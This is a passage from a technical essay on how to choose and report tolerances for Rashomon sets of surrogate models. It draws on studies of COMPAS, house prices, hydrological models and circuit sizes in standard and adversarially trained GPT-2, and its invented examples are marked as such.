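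| Variables scrambled | Reliance of the reference | Range in the set | Range with 95% bootstrap interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00–1.56 | 1.00–1.73 |
| Age, prior offences and charge | 2.78 | 1.77–3.61 | 1.62–3.96 |

Scrambling race and sex raises the error of an admitted surrogate by at most 56%, and at least one admitted surrogate does not rely on them at all. Scrambling age, prior offences and charge raises the error by at least 77%, so every admitted surrogate relies more on these variables than on race and sex. The bootstrap intervals overlap, which leaves some doubt about this. The overlap probably overstates the doubt, since the surrogate that relies most on race and sex need not be the one that relies least on the other variables.

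Fisher and colleagues note that no surrogate in the whole class has a reliance above 3.61 on age, prior offences and charge, however badly it imitates COMPAS. This upper limit is a trivial invariant because it holds at any tolerance. A wider tolerance could, however, raise the upper limit of 1.56 for race and sex.

They do not explain why they chose 10%. They use the same percentage in a toy example, and 10% of the noise variance in a simulation, so it seems to be a working convention. Setting the tolerance on separate data kept them from adjusting it to the results, but a different convention would have given a different limit on race and sex.

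### The share of statements that survive

Laberge and colleagues suggest choosing the tolerance by looking at how many statements remain true of every admitted model as it widens. For an input with d features, the best model makes d statements about whether each feature raises or lowers the prediction, and d(d − 1)/2 statements about which of two features matters more. That is d(d + 1)/2 in total. For N inputs, the surviving share is

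u(ε) = (number of statements that every admitted model agrees on) / (N × d(d + 1)/2).

A comparison between two features counts only if the models also agree on the direction of both. If the models disagree on whether an input's prediction is above or below average, that input contributes nothing.

For example, in the loan network with the correlation of 0.9 used before, the best linear surrogate implies three statements about an applicant whose income and savings are both one standard deviation above average: income raises the score, savings raise it, and income matters more. As the tolerance grows, the comparison fails first, at 0.0045, followed by the savings statement at 0.0171 and the income statement at 0.0684, so u falls from 1 to 2/3, then to 1/3, then to 0. The curve drops at each statement's critical tolerance, and it is steep wherever many critical tolerances lie close together.

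Laberge and colleagues used such a curve in their study of 1,446 house prices. They described each house by 15 features, which gives 120 statements per house, and fitted splines of three degrees of complexity. The test errors were too similar to separate the three, so they chose the middle one, whose statements disappeared most slowly. They set the tolerance at an excess error of 200 dollars, where they saw a bend in the curve, because they thought a slight increase in the tolerance should not make the statements fail.

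A curve can appear to bend at a tolerance where nothing special happens. With linear surrogates and squared error, a statement survives if m/s exceeds √ε, where m is the statement's margin and s is its sensitivity. If the values of m/s are spread evenly from zero upwards, the share of statements lost is proportional to √ε, so the curve falls steeply and then flattens at any scale. A common way to locate a bend is to draw a straight line between the ends of the curve and find the point on the curve furthest from it. On a square-root curve, that point is always a quarter of the way along the tolerance axis, so extending the plot from 400 to 800 moves the bend from 100 to 200. Laberge and colleagues chose their bend by eye, and their curve may not have exactly this shape, but the width of the plot could still affect where a bend seems to be.

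They also argue from cost that 200 dollars is negligible when houses sell for 50,000 to 500,000. That is true on average, but for the cheapest house, which sold for 52,000 dollars, the admitted models predicted anything from 40,000 to 83,000. For a house that sold for 466,000, they predicted 350,000 to 415,000.

These wide ranges can occur with a small excess because squared errors add up. If the best model's typical error were 30,000 dollars, an excess of 200 dollars would allow another model's predictions to differ from the best model's by about 3,500 dollars on a typical house. The range for one house is wider still, because its lowest and highest predictions come from the models that differ most on that house. For a linear model, the average of s² over the houses equals the number of weights. With about 30 weights, predictions could typically move by √30 × 3,500, or about 19,000 dollars,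 in either direction, which can matter to a house's owner even when the tolerance is negligible for the average house.

### Choosing a tolerance by how many conclusions it leaves

The bend rule is partly circular. If an analyst picks a tolerance that lets many statements survive, the number that survive is poor evidence that good models agree. Laberge and colleagues consider it an important finding that their method still recovers some structure, since it could have left nothing of interest. But in the house-price study they chose both the tolerance and the type of spline from the curve showing how many statements survive. They had also removed strongly correlated features beforehand because they suspected these would increase disagreement.

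The rule has a reasonable defence. It looks for a tolerance at which the number of statements is stable, not the one that maximises the number, which would be an excess of zero. An analyst who sees only the total can't steer the choice towards a favoured conclusion about garages, for example. Each surviving statement is also true of every model within 200 dollars of the best, however the analyst arrived at 200. The circularity undermines only the further step of treating those models as *the* good ones.

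Individual statements can still be sensitive to the tolerance where the total is stable. Even on a flat part of the curve, a statement with a critical tolerance of 205 dollars would pass at 200 and fail after a very small increase. The analyst could also check whether the bend depends on the target by shuffling the target values, refitting and redrawing the curve. If the bend stays in the same place, it probably reflects the features and the type of model.

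Laberge and colleagues relied more on judgement in their study of census incomes. They chose a tolerance at which 54% of statements survived and the bound on the error rate was 0.17, about 0.03 above the best test error, and called it reasonable. They acknowledge that it is unclear what a good value would be, and say that most studies of Rashomon sets share this problem.

*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* chose its 15% tolerance from a curve that counts models instead of statements. The candidates were 85 models from six families. On the California house prices, the number admitted stayed at 16 from a tolerance of about 10% upwards, and the paper picked 15% as a "stabilized midpoint" of the sweep. This avoids the circularity, because the number of models does not depend on what they agree about. The set is also the same at every tolerance on the flat part of the curve.

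But the flat stretch depends on which models the researchers trained. All 16 admitted models were boosting models, which build a prediction from many small trees, and they seem to have been the only boosting models in the pool (four variants with four random seeds each). The curve was probably flat because every boosting model had already been admitted and the next family was much worse. A few half-trained boosting models could have filled the gap. The paper also used 15% for a second dataset, on wine quality, where it admitted 11 boosting models and apparently excluded others from the same family.

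### Convention and the dispute in hydrology

Many tolerances are round numbers chosen with little justification, such as the 5% used by Coker and colleagues and the 10% used by Fisher and colleagues. A convention is useful because analysts cannot adjust it after seeing the results, but the same percentage can be strict for one loss and lenient for another.

Hydrologists have argued about such cut-offs for decades. Their models predict a river's flow from rainfall, and many parameter settings reproduce the recorded flow about equally well, which Keith Beven calls "equifinality". In 1992, Beven and Andrew Binley introduced generalised likelihood uncertainty estimation (GLUE). The modeller draws thousands of parameter settings at random, scores each against the recorded flow, discards those below a threshold, and weights the predictions of the rest by their scores. The modeller chooses both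 the threshold and the way of scoring largely by judgement.

Statisticians objected to this freedom. Mantovan and Todini argued in 2006 that GLUE's informal scores break the rules of Bayesian inference, so extra data does not necessarily make the modeller more certain. In 2008, Stedinger and colleagues tested the method on a linear regression, where the correct answer is known, and found that it gave valid uncertainty intervals only when the score properly described the errors.

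The two sides can weight the same model very differently. Suppose one parameter setting's squared error over 1,000 days is 2% higher than the best setting's. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, its likelihood is about 1/20,000 of the best one's, so a formal analysis gives it almost no weight, while an informal score might weight the two settings almost equally. Beven, Smith and Freer replied to the critics in 2008 that real errors don't fit these assumptions. Rain gauges miss storms and the models have the wrong structure, so errors persist from day to day, and 1,000 days contain much less information than the formula assumes.

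This reply applies even more strongly to surrogates of a deterministic network, because all their error comes from having the wrong form. The critics are still right that an arbitrary threshold gives no probability that the set's range contains the truth.

*A manifesto for the equifinality thesis* (Beven, 2006) had already proposed a stricter way to choose the threshold. Before running the model, the modeller sets "limits of acceptability" around the observations, based on how uncertain the measurements are and what the model is for. A model has to stay within these limits. If none does, the modeller rejects them all and looks for what is wrong with the model or the data.

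For the loan network, the bank could require a surrogate's score to be within 0.05 of the network's score on every application. The network's outputs have no measurement error, so the limit would have to come from how the surrogate will be used, as under the cost rule. Unlike a ceiling on the average loss, this requirement would exclude a surrogate that is badly wrong about one small region. It is also very hard to meet. A surrogate with a 99.9% chance of meeting the limit on each application, independently, would have only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of meeting it on all 10,000. The bank would probably have to allow some failures, and it should fix that number in advance too, so that it can't keep relaxing the rule until a surrogate it likes passes.

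## Reporting how conclusions change across tolerances

When no single tolerance is clearly right, an analyst can report how each conclusion changes with the tolerance. This matters most when two reasonable tolerances give opposite answers. That happened in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026), which compared two versions of GPT-2 small to examine whether a network with simpler internal features also has smaller circuits.

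Elimadi trained one GPT-2 checkpoint further in two ways, using the same billion tokens in the same order. The standard model learned to predict text as usual. The robust model also went through adversarial training, in which it had to predict text while an attack altered its word representations to make it fail. Both models got over 99% of indirect object prompts right. The robust model seemed simpler inside, with 1,196 sparse autoencoder features active on this task, compared with 1,612 in the standard model.

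To find circuits, Elimadi ranked the network's 32,491 edges by their estimated effect on 200 prompts and kept the top k. The faithfulness score is the circuit's margin for the correct name, scaled so that the whole network scores 100%. Elimadi tested 16 values of k, including 512, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000, and recorded the first to reach each threshold.

| Threshold | Standard | Robust | Three other robust models | Standard, second text collection | Robust, second text collection |
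|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 | 512–1,000 | 1,000 | 512 |
| 80% and 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 | 1,000–2,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 |

In the main pair (first two columns of results), the standard model has the smaller circuit at 70%, the models tie at 80% and 85%, and the robust model has the smaller circuit at 90% and 95%. The three other robust models were trained with weaker attacks or with less weight on the attacks. Two more adversarial models failed a check on whether their robustness was real, but they also needed fewer edges than the standard model at 90% and 95%.

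### Is 85% the right place to draw the line?

Elimadi argues that the results below 85% should not count as a comparison of circuit sizes, because neither subgraph reproduces the behaviour well enough to be a circuit. This is reasonable, since we learn little about a network from the size of an unfaithful circuit. But Elimadi gives no reason for setting the cutoff at 85% instead of 75% or 90%, and this cutoff excludes the only threshold in the table at which the standard model did better. Elimadi chose the discovery method before comparing the models, but does not say that the cutoff was also chosen beforehand. Elimadi does publish the results on both sides of the cutoff, so readers can judge for themselves.

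It is also unclear what 85% means. Under the stated formula, a circuit scores zero when every edge carries its value from an altered prompt, so a circuit with one unaltered edge should score close to zero, but the reported scores for one edge are −0.97 and −0.98. These scores look like the circuit's margin divided by the whole network's margin, without the subtraction in the formula. The altered prompts swap the two names, which reverses the correct answer and should roughly reverse the margin, so that ratio would be close to −1.

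If so, applying the formula would raise the standard model's score at 512 edges from 0.73 to about 0.86 and the robust model's from 0.61 to about 0.80. The models would then tie at 70%, and the standard model would need fewer edges at 85%, which is within the range Elimadi accepts. The robust model would still have the smaller circuit at 95%.

A better reason to discount the 70% result is that it did not replicate well. One of the other robust models tied with the standard model at 70%, and the order was reversed on the second text collection. The 95% result held in every comparison. However, the robust models trained on the first collection were all compared with the same standard model, so if that model was unusual, all of those comparisons would be affected. The only other standard model was trained on the second collection.

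The size of the gap at high thresholds is less certain. The standard model's score rises only from 0.87 to 0.91 between 1,000 and 8,000 edges. It reaches 90% at 4,000 edges, but would reach it at 2,000 if its scores were 0.01 higher and at 8,000 if they were 0.01 lower. Elimadi did not resample the prompts. In the circuit-transfer experiments by Rai and colleagues, which also used 200 test prompts, the median noise floor was 5.6 points.

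Using the first crossing also makes the robust model look better at 95%. Its score is 0.97 at 2,000 edges, falls to 0.92 at 4,000 and rises to 0.98 at 8,000. If a circuit size counted only when all larger tested sizes also passed, the robust model would need 8,000 edges instead of 2,000. The standard model would still need 16,000, so the robust model's advantage would shrink from eightfold to twofold.

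### Why the comparison can reverse

Here, the answer to which model had the smaller circuit changed with the tolerance, because "the standard model has the smaller circuit" compares two Rashomon sets, one for each network. An invariant must hold for every surrogate in a single set, so it cannot return once a wider tolerance has removed it.

Each network does have its own invariants, such as "every admitted circuit has more than 1,000 edges". The critical tolerance of this claim is the loss of the most faithful circuit with 1,000 edges or fewer. The table gives these tolerances for the main pair, using the reported scores and measuring loss in points below the whole network's score.

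| Claim: every admitted circuit has more than ... | Critical tolerance, standard | Critical tolerance, robust |
|---|---|---|
| 512 edges | 27 points | 39 points |
| 1,000 edges | 13 points | 9 points |
| 2,000 edges | 11 points | 3 points |
| 4,000 edges | 10 points | 3 points |
| 8,000 edges | 9 points | 2 points |

At a tolerance of 10 points, the robust model has an admitted 1,000-edge circuit and the standard model does not. At 30 points, the standard model has an admitted 512-edge circuit and the robust model does not. The comparison reverses because 512-edge circuits are admitted at a lower tolerance for the standard model, while larger circuits are admitted at a lower tolerance for the robust model.

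These values cover only the circuits Elimadi tested, one of each size. A better search could find more faithful circuits of the same size, which would lower the critical tolerances and might change the order.

### Averaging over all thresholds

Another way to avoid choosing a threshold is to average over circuit sizes. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, uses the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. It also measures the area between that curve and perfect faithfulness, because a circuit can perform a task well without closely matching the network.

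An average still depends on how much weight each size gets. Elimadi calculated the area on a logarithmic axis, where going from 1 edge to 2 counts as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. The standard model had the higher average, 0.87 against 0.60. On an ordinary axis, the same scores average about 0.94 for the standard model and 0.96 for the robust one, so the order reverses again. A single average also doesn't show the crossing, which is the most informative part of the result.

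### Listing claims by critical tolerance

An analyst can list each claim with its critical tolerance instead of choosing one tolerance, then compare each critical tolerance with the noise floor and the largest acceptable error. The largest acceptable error is usually a limit on the total loss, so the analyst has to subtract the reference's loss to turn it into a tolerance.

In this invented example, small trees imitate a loan network. The most faithful tree, with a loss of 0.020, is the reference, and the noise floor is 0.004. The bank can accept a loss of up to 0.035, so its largest acceptable tolerance is 0.015.

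| Claim (all numbers invented) | Loss of most faithful counterexample | Critical tolerance | Random trees that satisfy the claim | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income matters more than savings | 0.022 | 0.002 | 50% | Not supported |
| The tree uses debt | 0.029 | 0.009 | 40% | Depends on the tolerance |
| The tree uses income | 0.052 | 0.032 | 45% | True of every acceptable tree |
| The tree uses at most five inputs | none exists | none | 100% | Trivial |

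The claim about income and savings fails at a tolerance below the noise floor. Its counterexample is 0.002 worse than the reference, and measurement noise alone could produce that difference, so the analyst has no grounds for excluding it. The claim that the tree uses income holds for this bank, because any tree that ignores income has a loss the bank would not accept.

The claim about debt falls between the two limits. Its counterexample, a tree with a loss of 0.029, is measurably less faithful than the reference but still good enough for the bank. Readers can keep the claim only if they need a loss below 0.029. A single cut-off would have hidden this choice by either including or omitting the claim.

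If the noise floor is higher than the largest acceptable tolerance, the measurements are too imprecise to show which surrogates are faithful enough. With a floor of 0.020, for example, a counterexample measured at 0.017 above the reference might be as faithful as the reference or too unfaithful to use. The analyst should test on more inputs or reduce the variation between fits before drawing conclusions.

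The critical tolerance is a measured difference between two losses, so it needs an error margin. The analyst should also report how thorough the search was, because an incomplete search gives only an upper limit on this tolerance. The claim about income would need rechecking if the analyst had tried only ten trees that don't use income.

When a conclusion is a quantity, such as how much income contributes to a score, the analyst can plot its lowest and highest values among the admitted surrogates against the tolerance. At each tolerance, the range between the two curves is a tethered hacking interval, as defined in *A Theory of Statistical Inference for Ensuring the Robustness of Scientific Results*. The critical tolerance of "income raises the score" is the tolerance at which the lower curve reaches zero.

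### Must every surrogate agree?

With a critical tolerance, one counterexample is enough to defeat a claim. An analyst could instead keep any claim that holds for, say, 90% of the admitted surrogates. Laberge and colleagues reject this mainly because majority rankings can be circular, as in the earlier three-surrogate example. Rankings that every surrogate shares are always transitive, so if income ranks above age and age ranks above debt, then income ranks above debt.

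A circle can also appear as the tolerance widens. Suppose one surrogate ranks the inputs (income, age, debt) and has a loss of 0.020, a second ranks them (age, debt, income) and has a loss of 0.021, and a third ranks them (debt, income, age) and has a loss of 0.022.

| Highest loss admitted | Rankings all surrogates share | Rankings most surrogates share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.020 | income above age, age above debt, income above debt | the same three |
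| 0.021 | age above debt | age above debt |
| 0.022 | none | income above age, age above debt, debt above income |

Between the first row and the last, the majority's ranking of income and debt reverses, which cannot happen under unanimity.

A 90% rule prevents cycles of fewer than ten inputs, but not longer ones. If ten surrogates rank ten inputs in the same circular order, each starting one place later than the last, nine of the ten rank each input above the next one in the circle. The house-price study had 15 features, enough for such a cycle. Even without a cycle, the rule can leave out comparisons that the others imply. If 90% of surrogates rank income above age and 90% rank age above debt, as few as 80% might rank income above debt, which is too few to report. Laberge and colleagues note that post-processing can restore transitivity, but makes it hard to tell why a particular comparison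 is present or absent.

Claims that aren't about rankings raise a similar problem. Suppose there are 20 faithful circuits and 20 edges, and each circuit lacks a different edge. Each edge is in 95% of the circuits, so a 90% rule accepts all 20 claims that "this edge belongs to the circuit", even though no circuit contains all 20 edges. Requiring unanimity avoids this problem because every accepted claim is then true of every admitted surrogate.

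The main objection to requiring unanimity is that one poor surrogate can block a claim. Laberge and colleagues reply that a slightly lower tolerance will exclude a surrogate that disagrees if it is worse than the rest. But an analyst who lowers the tolerance after seeing which surrogate disagrees could exclude any inconvenient one with a high enough loss. Publishing the critical tolerance avoids this, because readers can see how much worse that surrogate is and decide whether it should count.

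The objection is stronger when the class of surrogates is very large. A language model has so many possible circuits that a thorough search might find a contrived counterexample to almost any claim about edges. The analyst could reasonably exclude contrived circuits by limiting their size or form, but should set these limits before searching. Otherwise, the analyst could choose limits that exclude inconvenient counterexamples.

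### Reporting proportions instead

Before UNIVERSE, Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* what share of good models rely on a variable, and by how much. They were concerned that the Rashomon set changes with the data. When they resampled a dataset of 124 rows 500 times, the sets ranged from ten models to more than 10,000. In one resample, a variable's importance ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 across the set, so some good models did not need it. In another, its importance ranged from 0.33 to 0.36, so every good model needed it.

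Their method resamples the data many times, finds the Rashomon set for each resample, and calculates

RID(k) = average over resamples of (number of models in the set with importance at most k) / (number of models in the set).

This is the Rashomon Importance Distribution (RID), and 1 − RID(0) is the average share of good models in which the variable has positive importance. The definition also works for surrogates if the network's outputs replace the labels.

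Donnelly and colleagues used small decision trees to predict which of 14,614 HIV-infected cells had high levels of the virus's RNA. The gene LINC00486 had positive importance in 78.4% of good trees, the highest share of any variable. Requiring all good trees to agree would rarely have identified the gene as important, because the range of its importance included zero in 96.2% of the resamples.

The proportion is useful for choosing which genes to study next, since experiments are expensive. Donnelly and colleagues also describe it as strong evidence that LINC00486 is necessary for good models, but in 96.2% of resamples, at least one good tree did not benefit from the gene. The results support only the weaker claim that most good trees in this class use LINC00486.

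Proportions can be less sensitive to the tolerance than ranges. Donnelly and colleagues varied the tolerance from 0.75 to 1.25 times its original value and checked how often their intervals contained a variable's true importance in simulated data. In one simulation, the rate stayed between 87.2% and 88.8%, while the rate for a method that used the Rashomon set without resampling varied between 60.5% and 75.6%. These rates measure how often the intervals are right, and the share of models that support a particular claim may still change with the tolerance.

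### Proportions depend on how we count

Reporting the proportion of surrogates that agree requires a rule for counting them, while reporting whether they all agree does not. The Rashomon Importance Distribution gives each resample equal weight. Suppose three resamples have sets of 10, 1,000 and 10,000 models, and 90%, 50% and 20% of these models, respectively, use income. Weighting the resamples equally gives an average share of 53%. Pooling all the models would give 23%, because most of them come from the largest set.

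The same surrogate can also appear several times in different forms. A tree that approves an applicant only if income is high and debt is low can check either input first. Both versions make identical decisions, but software for listing trees counts them separately. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (McTavish, Boner and colleagues, 2025) converts each tree to a logical formula shared by all its equivalent versions, then counts the distinct trees within 0.02 of the best objective, which combines error with a penalty for size.

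| Dataset | Trees listed | Trees with distinct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 12,785 | 2,135 |
| Coupon | 666 | 55 |
| Wine quality | 6,936 | 1,409 |
| Breast cancer | 24,052 | 4,657 |

These are averages over five subsets of each dataset. Between about 80% and 92% of the listed trees were duplicates. Decision rules that can be written in more ways get more weight. For example, if six of ten trees are versions of one rule that uses income and the other four are distinct rules that do not, removing duplicates lowers the share that use income from 60% to 20%.

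The effect on real data can be much smaller. When McTavish and colleagues removed duplicates from the Rashomon Importance Distribution for COMPAS, the cumulative shares for three important variables changed by at most about six percentage points. In a simulation where each variable's true importance was known, removing duplicates brought the distribution about 22% closer to it.

Duplicates can affect unanimity on claims about how a tree is written, such as which input it checks first, but not on claims about the decisions it makes. *Compressing Collections of Trees with Decision Equivalence* (2026) notes that importance measures satisfying standard axioms are the same for all equivalent trees. Gini importance can differ between equivalent trees because it depends on the order of the checks, and the paper describes this as a flaw in the measure.

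Even after the analyst removes exact duplicates, two trees that differ on only one applicant still count separately. Trees that differ only on impossible inputs, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience, also count separately unless the analyst rules out those inputs.

With a continuous class, Donnelly and colleagues measure the volume of the set instead, usually in terms of the model's parameters. Suppose each admitted surrogate has one weight, which can be anywhere from 1 to 4. Measured by volume, two-thirds of the surrogates have a weight above 2, but the share is one-half if the analyst uses the logarithm of the weight as the parameter. This choice doesn't affect whether the surrogates are unanimous, because some have a weight of 2 or less either way.

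Circuits raise the same issue. Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, prunes a graph of a language model's computation under several settings and records how often each edge survives. Edges that survive every time form the core, those that survive at least half the time are "contingent", and the rest are "noise". These labels depend on which settings the analyst includes. With three nested settings, 73% of the edges that appeared were noise, because they survived only the loosest setting. A fourth, even looser setting would also keep those edges, so they would survive two of the four settings and become contingent.

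Nested settings also make the core uninformative, because an edge that survives the strictest setting survives all the others. When Parekh used three nested settings, the core was identical to the circuit from a single setting on all 50 prompts for one model. With nine settings that were strict in different ways, this happened on only eight prompts. Even then, the shares describe the chosen settings, not the probability that an edge matters to the network.

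### What to decide before looking at the results

An analyst who reports critical tolerances does not have to choose a tolerance in advance, but several other choices can still affect the results. The analyst should therefore first fix the loss and its scale, the input distribution, the reference, and the class of surrogates, including its complexity budget. The scale matters because it may determine which of Elimadi's models has the smaller circuit at 85%.

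Analysts should also choose which claims to report before testing them. An analyst who tests 200 claims and publishes only the ten with the highest critical tolerances gives the impression of much more agreement than there is. One remedy is to report every claim of a given kind, such as all comparisons between pairs of inputs.

An analyst should search equally hard for counterexamples to every claim, for example by setting the same number of searches or the same computing time for each. Searching longer can lower a claim's measured critical tolerance but never raise it, so an analyst who searches less for counterexamples to a welcome claim can make it look safer than an unwelcome one.

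The analyst should also decide in advance how to set the noise floor and the largest acceptable error, because they determine how readers interpret each critical tolerance. If the report includes proportions, the analyst should decide how to count surrogates and handle duplicates. For circuit sizes, the choice is whether a size counts when it first passes or only when all larger tested sizes also pass.

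Choosing a rule in advance prevents an analyst from adjusting it to suit the results, but doesn't ensure that the rule is a good one. Mahale fixed the plan for *Explanation Multiplicity* before the main experiment, and circuits that performed close to guessing still passed its acceptance rule. A plan should therefore also include the random-surrogate control described earlier.
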